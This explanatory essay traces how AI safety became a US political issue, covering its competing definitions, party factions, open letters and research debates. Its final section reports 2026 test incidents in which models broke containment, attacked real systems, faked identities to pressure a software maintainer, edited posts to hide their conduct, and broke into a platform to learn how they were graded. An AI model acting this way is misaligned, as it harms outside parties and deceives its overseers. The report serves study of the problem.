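# The politicisation of AI safety: research priority, public advocacy and party conflict

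## What do "AI safety" and "politicisation" mean here?

AI safety is research and policy meant to keep artificial intelligence (AI) systems from causing serious harm, especially by escaping human control or helping someone do catastrophic damage. Researchers have argued for more than a decade over how much money and attention the subject deserves. In the United States the argument has since become political, with presidents, senators and campaign donors taking sides.

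The situation in early December 2026 is a fair example. Democrats take control of Congress in January, and AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reports that the leading proposals include federal safety standards, mandatory incident reporting and continuous independent evaluation of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time). President Trump resists anything that might slow the industry and prefers companies to police themselves under a voluntary accord that he and their chief executives signed in September. But some Republicans have joined Democrats in proposals to slow development, so the split is not entirely along party lines. Lawmakers have also not agreed on preemption, which would let a federal law override state ones.

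### Four things people mean by "AI safety"

Hardly anyone says they oppose AI safety. In 2024, Axios' *AI safety becomes a partisan battlefield* compared the phrase to "election integrity", which everyone supports but people define differently.

The oldest meaning of "AI safety" concerns control. According to Axios, the phrase came into use in the mid-2010s among researchers who feared that an advanced AI would develop aims hostile to humanity and deceive people to achieve them. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) sets out the usual reasoning. As systems become more capable, they gain agency, roughly the ability to carry out long sequences of actions without supervision. Resources help with almost any goal, so such a system will tend to gather them, which will eventually conflict with what people need. Researchers who make this argument cite training runs in which designers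 specified a reward badly or a system learned a goal that nobody intended. The most extreme danger is existential risk, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects.

Other speakers mean protection against people who would use AI as a weapon. Specialists often call this security, and *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) limits "safety" to unintended harm. Governments have moved towards the security label. When Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in 2023, then prime minister Rishi Sunak gave it a remit running from bias and misinformation to the most extreme risks, according to The Independent. In February 2025 ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute. In their announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, they put chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse at the centre of its work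 and ruled out a focus on "bias or freedom of speech". The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, insisted that the institute's work would not change, so the new name may reflect which word ministers found usable more than any change in the research.

Four months later Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, removed "safety" from the American institute's name as well. In the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained of censorship "under the guise of national security". The renamed body still tests models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, but the announcement does not list loss of control among the risks.

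Politicians may also use "AI safety" to mean protecting children. The GUARD Act, a bill from the Missouri Republican Josh Hawley, would ban AI companion chatbots for minors. Reason's *Democrats and Republicans Both Want To Regulate AI* (2026) reports 12 Senate co-sponsors, eight Democrats and four Republicans, and calls it the most likely of current AI bills to become law. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, criticises the bill, warning that age checks could tie every chatbot conversation to a verified identity. The White House's legislative framework of March 2026 asks Congress to protect children and, according to AP's summary, does not mention loss of control. A senator can therefore vote for "AI safety" in this sense while opposing every bill on frontier models.

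The last meaning is content moderation, which accounts for much of the hostility on the right. After ChatGPT appeared in 2022, companies fitted their models with guardrails, filters meant to reduce falsehoods, bias and hate speech. Some of the corrections went wrong, as when Google's Gemini drew America's founding fathers as Black, and conservatives took this as proof that the companies were building "woke" AI. In July 2025 Trump signed the order published in the Federal Register as *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), which limits federal agencies to buying language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. The order uses the language of extinction risk for a different concern, calling diversity, equity and inclusion "an existential threat to reliable AI". Some commentators extend the criticism from the filters to the whole field. The Dossier's opinion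 piece *The 'AI Safety' Movement Is About Thought Control, Not Runaway Superintelligence*, for example, presents safety research as a cover for "automated censorship".

*The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'* (Albergotti, 2024) reports that an attendee at a White House advisory committee meeting worried that a wider definition would make AI safety a synonym for "woke AI". Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned of extinction from AI, wanted one name for stopping AI from killing everyone and another for making bank loans fair. Alondra Nelson, who led the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, replied that safety work had always been broad and that the narrow definition was newer.

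Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue on principle for a broad definition. Under what they call the Safety Conception, a research project belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, so work on bias or privacy counts. They have a point about consistency, since many researchers accept that definition when asked but then act as though only future catastrophes count. But a term that covers every harm is little use for tracing a political fight in which one side attacks content filters and the other defends tests for bioweapons. Tying AI safety to serious harm, with an emphasis on control and catastrophic misuse, distinguishes the filters from the tests.

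### Three disputes under one name

Researchers disagree about whether AI safety is a research priority, meaning that it deserves more money, people or attention than rival subjects, and not just some study. Yann LeCun, then a senior AI scientist at Meta, took the sceptical side in 2024, writing that before anyone worried about controlling systems much smarter than people, there should be "the beginning of a hint of a design" for one smarter than a house cat. Evidence can inform this dispute by showing how fast systems improve, whether they misbehave, and whether current safety research will help with later systems.

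Safety advocates and ethics advocates disagree about which harms should take priority. AI ethics is research and advocacy centred on present harms such as discrimination, surveillance and the exploitation of workers. Some of its advocates think that discussing a hypothetical superintelligence distracts from these harms. In 2024, Yudkowsky suspected that bias researchers were stretching the word "safety" to end work on preventing extinction. Both groups believe AI can do grave damage, so evidence that AI is dangerous does not resolve their disagreement. They are competing for attention, funding and recognition as experts, which is why Harding and Kirk-Giannini think the boundary of the field matters.

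Parties, meanwhile, fight over regulation. *Washington's AI paralysis* (Basu, 2026) describes a range of positions. At one end, Trump wants to build faster and regulate less. At the other, a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would ban superintelligence (AI that exceeds human intelligence), with up to 20 years in prison for violators. A plan by the Republican John Thune and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar falls between the two and would make companies test for catastrophic risks and report them.

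A view on one of these disputes does not commit anyone to a view on the others. David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI, says that laboratories which think the frontier is moving too fast can slow themselves down without using Washington to restrain their competitors. He and his allies suspect regulatory capture, in which an industry, or some firms in it, shape rules to serve their own interests. That objection would still have some force even if the danger were real. On the other side, Sanders told the Senate in December that the experts' fears might prove misplaced but that he would still "rather be safe than sorry", as Giella (2026) reported in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*. Trump answered calls for regulation in September with a claim about the evidence rather than the law, denouncing an "AI Hoax", as the Los Angeles Times quoted him in *Americans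 want AI safety, Trump doesn’t. Guess who’s winning* (2026).

### Politicisation, polarisation and sorting

Politicisation happens when a question that specialists used to handle becomes a matter of open political conflict. Scholars contest the details, but most would accept the basic idea in *Rethinking Politicisation* that something becomes a subject of political action when it was not one before. Researchers who study European Union politics usually look for three signs: the issue matters to more people, more kinds of people and organisations join the argument, and opinions move further apart.

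These signs need not appear together. WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI* reports that in November 2026 the Democratic senator John Hickenlooper named "affordability, accountability, and AI safety" as his party's three priorities for the next two years. It also reports that the Republican Ted Cruz hoped the parties could find "common ground on addressing catastrophic risk". AI safety is plainly politicised by now, but how far it is polarised is a separate question.

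Polarisation means that the views of opposing political groups grow further apart. This can happen even when both groups move in the same direction. Suppose a pollster asks 500 Democrats and 500 Republicans whether they worry that AI could cause a catastrophe, and asks again two years later.

| Invented poll | Democrats worried | Republicans worried | All worried | Gap between parties |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
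| First year | 50% | 46% | 48% | 4 points |
| Third year, version A | 78% | 58% | 68% | 20 points |
| Third year, version B | 70% | 26% | 48% | 44 points |

In version A, worry has risen by 12 points among Republicans and by 28 among Democrats. A journalist could accurately report both growing agreement that AI is dangerous and a party gap five times as wide as before.

Version B shows party sorting, in which existing opinions line up with party membership. Nobody has changed their mind about AI, but a hundred worried Republicans and a hundred unworried Democrats have switched parties. The gap has grown from 4 points to 44, while the country as a whole is exactly as worried as before. The same figures could also result if people stayed in their parties and equal numbers changed their minds in opposite directions. To distinguish the two explanations, a pollster has to interview the same people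 again rather than compare two separate samples.

Worry is also different from salience, which is how much an issue matters to people compared with other issues. In September 2026, AP and the research organisation NORC found that 64% of Americans thought AI was developing "too fast", but someone can hold that opinion without ever voting on it. An NBC exit poll in November came closer to measuring salience. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that 56% of voters in that poll called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice. However, the question combined AI with data centres, and a voter angry about a nearby data centre may have no view on superintelligence.

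A frame is a way of presenting an issue that stresses some aspects and so suggests what the problem is and who should solve it. Supporters of a rule that companies must test models before release can present it as protection from catastrophe, while opponents can present it as red tape that helps China take the lead. Schneier on Security's *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* advises readers to work out who is speaking from whether they describe the danger in terms of safety, ethics, security or economics. The advice is still useful, though less reliable since governments began to replace one of these words with another.

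An elite cue is a signal from a party leader or other prominent figure that followers use to form an opinion. Few voters have studied the testing of frontier models, but many know what Trump or Sanders thinks of it and can adopt that view without following the reasoning. Cues can also come from people outside politics. Mike Rogers, a Trump ally who ran for the Senate in Michigan, said that a warning from Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, had convinced him that development must slow down.

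### The main camps

Guides to the factions divide them differently. Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing* separates safety advocates from effective altruists, whose philanthropic movement aims to do the most good over the long term and funds much safety research. Gage, who runs the Higher Ground Institute, counts six factions, and her classification suits American politics best.

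| Camp | What it wants | Associated figures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Technology right | Faster development, light regulation, one federal law in place of state laws, and a lead over China | David Sacks, Marc Andreessen |
| Populist right | Slower development, protection for jobs, children and religious life, and less power for technology companies | Steve Bannon, Josh Hawley |
| Populist left | Public control over AI companies, and an end to their influence in politics | Bernie Sanders, Greg Casar |
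| Safety advocates | Binding rules for frontier developers, and for some a pause, to prevent catastrophe | Geoffrey Hinton, Daniel Kokotajlo |
| Ethics advocates | Action on bias, surveillance, labour abuses and concentrated power now | Timnit Gebru |
| Pragmatic regulators | Narrower rules on testing and reporting that can pass Congress | John Thune, Amy Klobuchar |

These camps overlap. Sanders fits two rows because he demands a ban on superintelligence, as safety advocates do, and attacks "Big Tech oligarchs", as populists do. He and Bannon shared a platform in September, but Sanders wants a treaty with China, while Bannon wants to cut China off from American AI altogether. Democrats are also split between compromise with Republicans and sweeping rules, according to Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026). It is also hard to know whom a camp represents. Humans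 First claims to represent Trump's base, but people familiar with the administration told Axios for *AI scrambles the political map* (2026) that the group has no influence in the White House.

The table leaves out two large groups. One sees AI as a "normal technology" that is powerful but will neither save nor destroy humanity. The other is most elected Republicans. *How AI Is Splitting the Right*, in The American Conservative, describes them as a business-friendly middle that usually votes with the technology right but could be persuaded to change its views.

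Money is much less evenly spread than opinion. Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each to the Leading the Future network, and OpenAI president Greg Brockman and Anna Brockman together gave $25 million. The network works through super PACs, which may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates. Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First Action, a nonprofit on the safety side. According to Gage, the ethics camp spent nothing on the 2026 campaign.

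## How did famous people's warnings shape the argument, 2014 to 2023?

Until 2014, the people asking whether humans could control a machine cleverer than themselves worked mostly at a few small institutes. That summer Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who ran one of them at Oxford, published *Superintelligence*. He treated a machine's intelligence and its goals as separate. A system could outthink every human being and still pursue something nobody wants, not out of hatred for people but because its makers described the goal badly. It would also have reason to resist correction, which would stop it from reaching the goal. Bostrom concluded that researchers should work out how to control such a system before anyone built one.

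The physicist Stephen Hawking had already raised the issue in the press. In May 2014 he and three colleagues wrote *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence* for The Independent, prompted by the film *Transcendence*. The article compared humanity's response to AI to hearing that aliens would land in a few decades and replying that we would leave the lights on. It made the fairly modest complaint that hardly anyone outside four nonprofit institutes was doing serious research on the risks. The headline named only Hawking, although Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, was the one AI researcher among the four writers.

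In August 2014, Elon Musk recommended Bostrom's book on Twitter and added that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes" (Pasick, 2014, *Elon Musk Says Robots Could Be More Dangerous Than Nukes*). In October he told students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that if he had to guess at the biggest existential threat, "it's probably that". He wanted "some regulatory oversight", perhaps international, and likened AI developers to a man who is sure he can control the demon he has summoned. *Elon Musk warns of existential risk from AI*, from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), which Musk advised, includes the passage. Journalists repeated the demon comparison but left out that he was guessing. Kedmey (2014), in *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like 'summoning the demon'*, wrote that Musk had spoken "in no uncertain terms".

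When a BBC interviewer asked Hawking in December about an upgrade to the software he used to communicate, he answered that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race". The BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind* also reported Musk's warning, now unhedged, that AI was "our biggest existential threat". Bostrom told reporters the same month that the threat was not immediate and that people still had firm control of existing systems.

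### What the sceptics were answering

AI researchers replied within weeks, mostly to the celebrities. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, in Robohub's *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014), complained of "high profile people who are in tech but not AI" and told readers to relax, since nobody was close to building a machine with intentions, benevolent or malevolent. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, opened an article with Musk's line about nuclear weapons and a warning from Hawking. In the text reposted in The Dragon's Tales' *Time to Talk Intelligently About AI* (2014), he argued that people were confusing intelligence with autonomy, and that a smart computer would not create its own goals or have a will of its own.

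Brooks's and Etzioni's answers work well against Musk's image of AI as a demon. They are much weaker against Bostrom's argument, in which people supply the goal and the trouble comes from how effectively the machine pursues it. Musk and Hawking are only partly to blame for this mismatch, because Brooks and Etzioni were also responding to Hollywood films. But a reader who followed the exchange in the press would have thought the dispute was about whether computers might turn evil.

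The best-known reply to these warnings came from Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese internet company Baidu. He said in early 2015 that he did not work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason that he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. The fuller version, in Jezebel's *The case against killer robots*, is a claim about priorities. Ng granted that overpopulation might one day be a serious problem on Mars, and that some AI might turn evil in hundreds or thousands of years, but he did not know how anyone could work productively on either now. Bostrom also thought the danger lay some way off, but the two men disagreed about how far off it was and whether useful work could begin before the dangerous machines existed.

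Ng did not want to forbid the research, and Fortune (2016) reported that he had no objection to committees on the subject as long as he did not have to sit on one. A year later he added a harsher charge, telling Stanford Graduate School of Business (2017) that hype about evil AI was covering up a more serious problem, job losses.

Safety researchers noticed that they were losing control of the debate. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded, complained in *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015) that the debate had turned into a vote on what the word "AI" called to mind, with one side picturing mad scientists and the other picturing technophobes afraid of robots. MIRI's own work depended on Bostrom's claims, so it had an interest in moving the discussion back to them, but its description fits what Brooks and Etzioni wrote.

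Who gave the warnings also affected where people thought the fear of AI had come from. The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang treated it as a product of Silicon Valley. Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018) pointed out that Bostrom and Yudkowsky had developed the theory and that technology tycoons took it up later. This correction is sound as far as it goes, but it also relies partly on famous supporters, including Hawking, who had endorsed the idea before the tycoons did.

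### The letter that sceptics could sign

Max Tegmark, one of Hawking's co-authors, was by then president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit founded in 2014 to reduce extreme risks from technology. In January 2015 the institute gathered AI researchers in Puerto Rico and published an open letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015). The letter is much calmer than the previous autumn's headlines. It names specific benefits, such as an end to disease and poverty, but refers to the dangers only as "potential pitfalls". Signatories recommended more research on keeping systems robust and beneficial, which they explained as "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". People could agree with this without believing in superintelligence or in any date for it. An attached document listed possible projects in fields from law and economics to computer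 security.

More than 70 scientists and safety researchers signed the letter at the start, according to CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), and the total eventually passed 11,000. The signatories included Yudkowsky, Bostrom, Musk and Hawking, as well as Demis Hassabis of the AI laboratory DeepMind and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Yann LeCun, whose doubts about controlling hypothetical machines would become well known, also signed, as did Etzioni, a month after his article. The letter asked for so little that critics could hardly attack it, and Ng's joke about Mars was a much better reply to the previous autumn's headlines than to the letter.

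Musk gave the institute $10 million a few days later. "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important," he explained, and the institute says their agreement moved him to donate. But he had already been warning about AI for months and hardly needed persuading. The letter probably gave him a respectable programme to fund.

In July the institute chose 37 teams from nearly 300 applicants and awarded them about $7 million. Kumar (2015), in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*, described projects on learning human preferences from behaviour, systems that explain their decisions, the economic effects of AI and human control of weapons. Only one of the six examples concerned superintelligent systems. In the week a new *Terminator* film opened, Tegmark said the danger of the Terminator scenario was that "it distracts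 from the real issues posed by future AI".

Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, contributed $1.186 million to the Future of Life Institute's grant competition. Its *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) described the competition as the first formal call for proposals in the field. Its *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) reported that grantees had produced 43 peer-reviewed papers and organised or joined 87 workshops. A programme director at the US National Science Foundation had also contacted Russell, partly because of the open letter, and Russell then pressed for similar language in one of the agency's funding calls. Open Philanthropy's staff thought the competition had made safety research look more legitimate, but they could not say by how much.

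Open Philanthropy's staff also feared that some applicants described their existing work as safety research and carried on as before. The projects averaged about $60,000 a year, which the staff reckoned was less than the cost of one graduate student. Open Philanthropy was evaluating its own grant, and the institute's staff read the evaluation before publication, so its criticisms are more informative than its praise. Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, sat on the review panel as Open Philanthropy's adviser. His support probably saved ten proposals from rejection in the first round, and four of them won grants.

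### Two appeals in 2023

The institute's next famous letter was far more demanding, and was dated 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on every laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, in a way that outsiders could verify. If companies would not agree quickly, the letter called on governments to impose a moratorium. It also called for new regulators, liability for harm, tracking of large computing clusters and public money for safety research.

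The signatories made a political claim that nobody had made in 2015, that such decisions "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders". Yet Kahn (2023) led with two tech leaders, Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, out of more than 1,100 early names, and gave less prominence to the most eminent scientist on the list, the Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio. Another signatory, Emad Mostaque, was himself running an AI developer, Stability AI.

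The letter's first footnote cited a paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues, perhaps to win over ethics researchers, but Bender and Gebru publicly rejected the letter for dwelling on imagined future minds instead of harms that companies were already causing. Ng and LeCun opposed a pause outright, while Yudkowsky refused to sign because he thought six months was far too short. The laboratories kept training models. That July, Musk announced his own AI company, xAI, which made it easy to dismiss the call for a pause as a rival's attempt to catch up, whatever he had intended.

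Two months after the pause letter, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a much shorter statement, a single sentence of 22 words. Signatories of the *Statement on AI Risk* agreed that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be a "global priority", alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war.

| | January 2015 | March 2023 | May 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
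| Organiser | Future of Life Institute | Future of Life Institute | Center for AI Safety |
| Danger, in the signatories' words | "potential pitfalls" | "loss of control of our civilization" | "extinction" |
| What they asked for | More research | A six-month pause, or else a government moratorium | A "global priority", with no measure attached |
| Who would have to act | Researchers and their funders | AI companies, then governments | Nobody in particular |
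| Signatures | More than 11,000 | More than 31,000 | Hundreds |

Each appeal described a greater danger than the last, but the demands were strongest in March 2023 and absent by May, which helps to explain who signed the May statement. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Hassabis and Amodei all signed, though none had backed a pause that would have stopped their own training runs. Two co-founders of xAI also signed, as did Bill Gates, the Democratic congressman Ted Lieu, the climate campaigner Bill McKibben and several Chinese professors.

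The organisers asked for so little because they wanted to create "common knowledge" that many experts took the worst risks seriously, so that each worried researcher would know that others were worried and that those others knew it too. Anyone who feared looking foolish could now point to Bengio or to Geoffrey Hinton, who had just left Google. In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, the centre's director, Dan Hendrycks, drew a comparison with nuclear weapons, saying that the world had cooperated against that danger and should make the same effort on AI.

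The Los Angeles Times (2023) asked in its headline whether the warning was a marketing ploy. Saying that a product might end humanity implies that it is very powerful, and two weeks earlier Altman had suggested to senators that government should license the most capable models, which might suit established firms. The suspicion is reasonable for the executives, but it is a poor explanation for Hinton's and Bengio's warnings, since neither had a model to sell. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, later told Congress that policymakers tended to hear talk of human-level AI as a pipe dream or a sales pitch, whereas engineers inside the companies were seriously trying to build it.

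### Baum's warning about doubt

In 2018 Seth Baum, executive director of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, wrote a paper on the political uses of scepticism about superintelligence, which the institute summarises in *Superintelligence Skepticism As A Political Tool*. He called scepticism politicised when people voice it publicly for some purpose other than understanding the subject better, and he thought AI companies might one day find politicised scepticism useful. His model was the tobacco industry, which from the 1950s worked to keep the link between smoking and cancer looking unsettled so that governments would not regulate cigarettes. Fossil-fuel companies later did much the same with climate change.

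He expected such a campaign to work unusually well. The people best placed to judge the danger also build the systems, as if cancer researchers had also grown tobacco. Many AI researchers were already sceptical, partly because their field had lost funding when earlier hype collapsed. Nobody can run a safe experiment on a superintelligence, so the uncertainty would last. Some developers, Facebook in particular, also control what many people read.

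The politicisation Baum found in 2018 was mild. Some academics seemed to be protecting the reputation of their field, and a few technology executives were dismissive, but nobody was paying for advertising campaigns. Etzioni apologised when he quoted a comparison of Bostrom with Donald Trump. Baum also accepted that the sceptics might be right.

Baum's forecast now looks about half right. The money he expected arrived through the Leading the Future network, and Trump's phrase "AI Hoax" closely resembles the tobacco industry's old denials. But in May 2023 the heads of the leading laboratories signed a statement warning of "extinction". Baum had briefly allowed for this, writing that companies might voice concern to look responsible and escape regulation, as polluters do when they advertise their green credentials. Some opponents of regulation, such as David Sacks, also object mainly to regulatory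 capture, an argument that doesn't depend on doubt about the risks.

The weaker part of the paper is its definition, which depends on motive. Outsiders can rarely establish why someone doubts a claim, and a campaigner could use the label to dismiss an honest sceptic. The definition also fits alarm as well as it fits doubt. Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* makes the opposite accusation, that stories about superintelligence "perform very intentional political work" by drawing American, British and European regulators towards speculative future systems. Both accusations can be true, and neither helps anyone decide how dangerous the technology is.

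### A change of messenger

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published another statement, fronted by different people. It called for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there was both "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that developers could proceed "safely and controllably". The requirement for public buy-in went beyond the earlier appeals, since the public could still refuse after scientists were satisfied.

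*The perpetual technological cage*, written by one of the signatories, reproduces the organisers' preamble, which borrowed the phrase "common knowledge" from the May 2023 statement. The earlier statement named extinction as the only risk from AI. The preamble listed economic obsolescence first, then losses of freedom, civil liberties, dignity and control, then national security, and finally extinction. This broader list could give people as different as trade unionists, libertarians and bishops a reason to sign.

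The Future of Life Institute plainly sought signatories from across politics. Its press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), advertised a "politically diverse coalition". Steve Bannon and the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck signed alongside Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser. Evangelical leaders, an adviser to the Pope and Mike Mullen, a retired admiral who had chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff under both George W. Bush and Obama, also signed. In its newsletter, *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*, the institute asked who would have predicted Bannon and Rice on the same letter. According to The Daily Beast, the campaign also reprinted old warnings from Musk and Altman, including Musk's 2014 line about "nukes".

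Hinton, Bengio and Russell signed as well, and Russell denied that this was a ban "in the usual sense", describing it as a demand for adequate safety measures. The headlines featured other signatories. O'Brien (2025) reported the launch for the Associated Press in *Prince Harry, Meghan Markle join with Steve Bannon and Steve Wozniak*, and the royal couple were the famous names in the coverage, as Hawking had been in 2014. The institute also released its own poll, in which 5% supported unregulated development. Tegmark used that figure to announce that 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence", which counts everyone outside the 5% as an opponent.

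The petition eventually gathered more than 134,000 signatures, but Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI "superintelligence"* (2025) noted that Silicon Valley had not heeded the institute's 2023 letter. The new coalition reached the populist right but not the technology right, and the political figures the institute advertised were nearly all out of office: a former adviser, a retired admiral, a former president of Ireland and seven former members of Congress. The following March, a serving politician, Florida's Republican governor Ron DeSantis, directed state agencies to work with the institute on protecting families from AI companion apps.

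## Is AI safety a legitimate research priority?

Whether AI safety is a legitimate research priority depends on whether it is sound science, with claims that evidence could support or refute, and whether it deserves money and people that would otherwise go to subjects such as bias in today's systems or preparing for pandemics. Many people think the research is sound but would still spend the next grant on something else.

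### What the published research looks like

Most peer-reviewed AI safety research is ordinary engineering. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, searched two large databases for work on safe, robust or aligned AI, traced more papers through the citations of 11 influential ones, and kept 383 after screening. The largest group dealt with noisy or unusual data that makes a system fail. Others covered inputs that attackers design to fool a model, agents that do damage while learning by trial and error, and ways to see how an opaque network reaches its answers. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh compare this research to the work that makes aircraft and nuclear plants reliable, which hardly anyone objects to funding.

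Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's review is less helpful on the part of the field that people argue about. The smallest of its eight categories held the papers on systems that resist correction or tamper with their own reward, along with a few on existential risk. They left out most preprints and all forum discussions, and they stopped collecting papers in November 2023, so they missed a lot of work on control. The result is also partly due to the search terms, since searching machine-learning papers for "robust" will turn up a great deal of robustness engineering.

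Whether research on loss of control is sound depends on whether anyone can test its claims. Seth Baum was right that nobody can safely experiment on a superintelligence, but researchers can experiment on existing models, and since the summer of 2026 they have had much better material to work with.

### The case for priority

People who want AI safety to have a bigger share of research money usually rely on five claims:

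- Highly capable AI systems are likely, and may come soon.
- Nobody can be sure of controlling them.
- Some mistakes with them could be impossible to undo.
- The research takes time, so it has to begin before those systems exist.
- Few people are doing it.

The problem would be serious if AI systems became highly capable, people lost control of them and the mistakes could not be undone. The claims about timing and neglect are reasons to think that one more researcher would make a difference. Critics have attacked all five claims, with more success against some than others.

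### How soon, and how suddenly

By late 2026 the claim about capability was the easiest to defend. In security tests that Anthropic reviewed that year, a model could work alone on a single exercise for roughly 10 to 34 hours. In November Meta's chief AI officer, Alexander Wang, wrote that "superintelligence is arriving" and that future models could automate AI research and improve themselves (Common Dreams, *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, 2026). Wang has products to sell, so his forecast is weaker evidence than what models can already do.

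The case for making AI safety a research priority does not depend on the word "superintelligence". A program that searches for security holes for thirty hours unsupervised is a control problem whatever we call it. ITWeb's *We need AI governance, not superintelligence hype* (2026) fairly objects that nobody has settled what intelligence is, so the word lumps together speed, recall, reasoning and judgement. But it more or less agrees that the problem exists whatever the label, adding that AI needs no ambitions of its own to do major harm.

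The more serious objection is about how quickly AI's capabilities have consequences. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the term doesn't mean minor. They argue that AI methods, applications and adoption move at different speeds, so the large economic and social effects will take decades. They expect people and organisations to mostly keep control in the meantime, with more and more of their work consisting of controlling AI. They conclude that staying in control will need neither drastic policy nor technical breakthroughs, and warn that drastic measures would backfire if AI did turn out to be normal.

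*AI as Normal Technology* argues more against emergency policy than against research. In Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary* (2026), Narayanan later called the existential worries "valid things to worry about" and said he was glad people were studying them.

*AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, argues that even if the effects of AI arrive gradually at first, it doesn't follow that the technology resembles earlier ones. Slow adoption is also only a partial safeguard. It protects a hospital or bank that has not yet installed the latest system, but it does nothing about a system that causes trouble before adoption, inside the laboratory that built it or the agency that tests it.

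### What the 2026 incidents showed about control

Until the summer of 2026, the evidence that people might lose control of AI came mostly from theory and small demonstrations. That summer, several companies and a government agency disclosed that models had attacked real computer systems during security tests. In the British and Anthropic tests, a model had to retrieve hidden data from a simulated network.

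| Who ran the test | How the model reached the internet | What it did there |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic (four incidents) | An outside partner's faulty set-up left a connection open | Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 systems installed. Opus 4.7 attacked a real company, copied user data and deleted records |
| UK AI Security Institute | Testers allowed it on purpose | Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to an open-source project and invented people to press for its approval |
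| OpenAI | Agents found a way out of containment | Hundreds of agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face to find out how the evaluation graded them |
| Meta | A testing error | A model exploited a weakness at another company |

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave the fullest count in its *Incident Report* (2026). AISI ran one exercise 122 times with seven models, and in 10 runs an agent went beyond the limits of the test. Anthropic's Mythos 5, which the company releases only to selected organisations, took 17 of the 19 actions AISI catalogued, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst case, the agent researched the people who maintained a real software project, created fake identities to push one of them into accepting its code and, when challenged, edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. AISI stopped the tests within about an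 hour of the alarm and found no resulting harm.

Security specialists mostly blamed the testers. In *AI agents went rogue again* (Scientific American, 2026), Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, said, "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." She thinks that talk of machines going rogue obscures the human decisions behind the incidents. Ciaran Martin, who founded Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said the common failure was that nobody was monitoring the tests. They have a strong case, because AISI had switched off the filters that normally block hacking and never told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a faulty prompt also made the exercise look impossible to complete legitimately.

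Carelessness explains how the models got out but is a poor explanation of what they did next. AISI saw the same conduct in some runs where the agent had everything it needed to solve the exercise properly. Anthropic itself started with the careless-testing explanation. In July it called its incidents closer to operational failures, because the models kept describing the internet as part of a simulation in the reasoning they wrote as they worked.

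In September Anthropic withdrew that judgement. Its researchers had restarted Mythos 5 from chosen points in the record, editing the evidence it saw each time. Stronger hints that the internet was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm but had little effect on its actions, and only unmistakable proof stopped it. Separate copies of the model, shown the same evidence without the history of the task, were much more likely to recognise a real system. The researchers concluded that the models had shown "biased reasoning", interpreting evidence in whatever way let the task continue, and "recklessness", continuing even where that could do harm.

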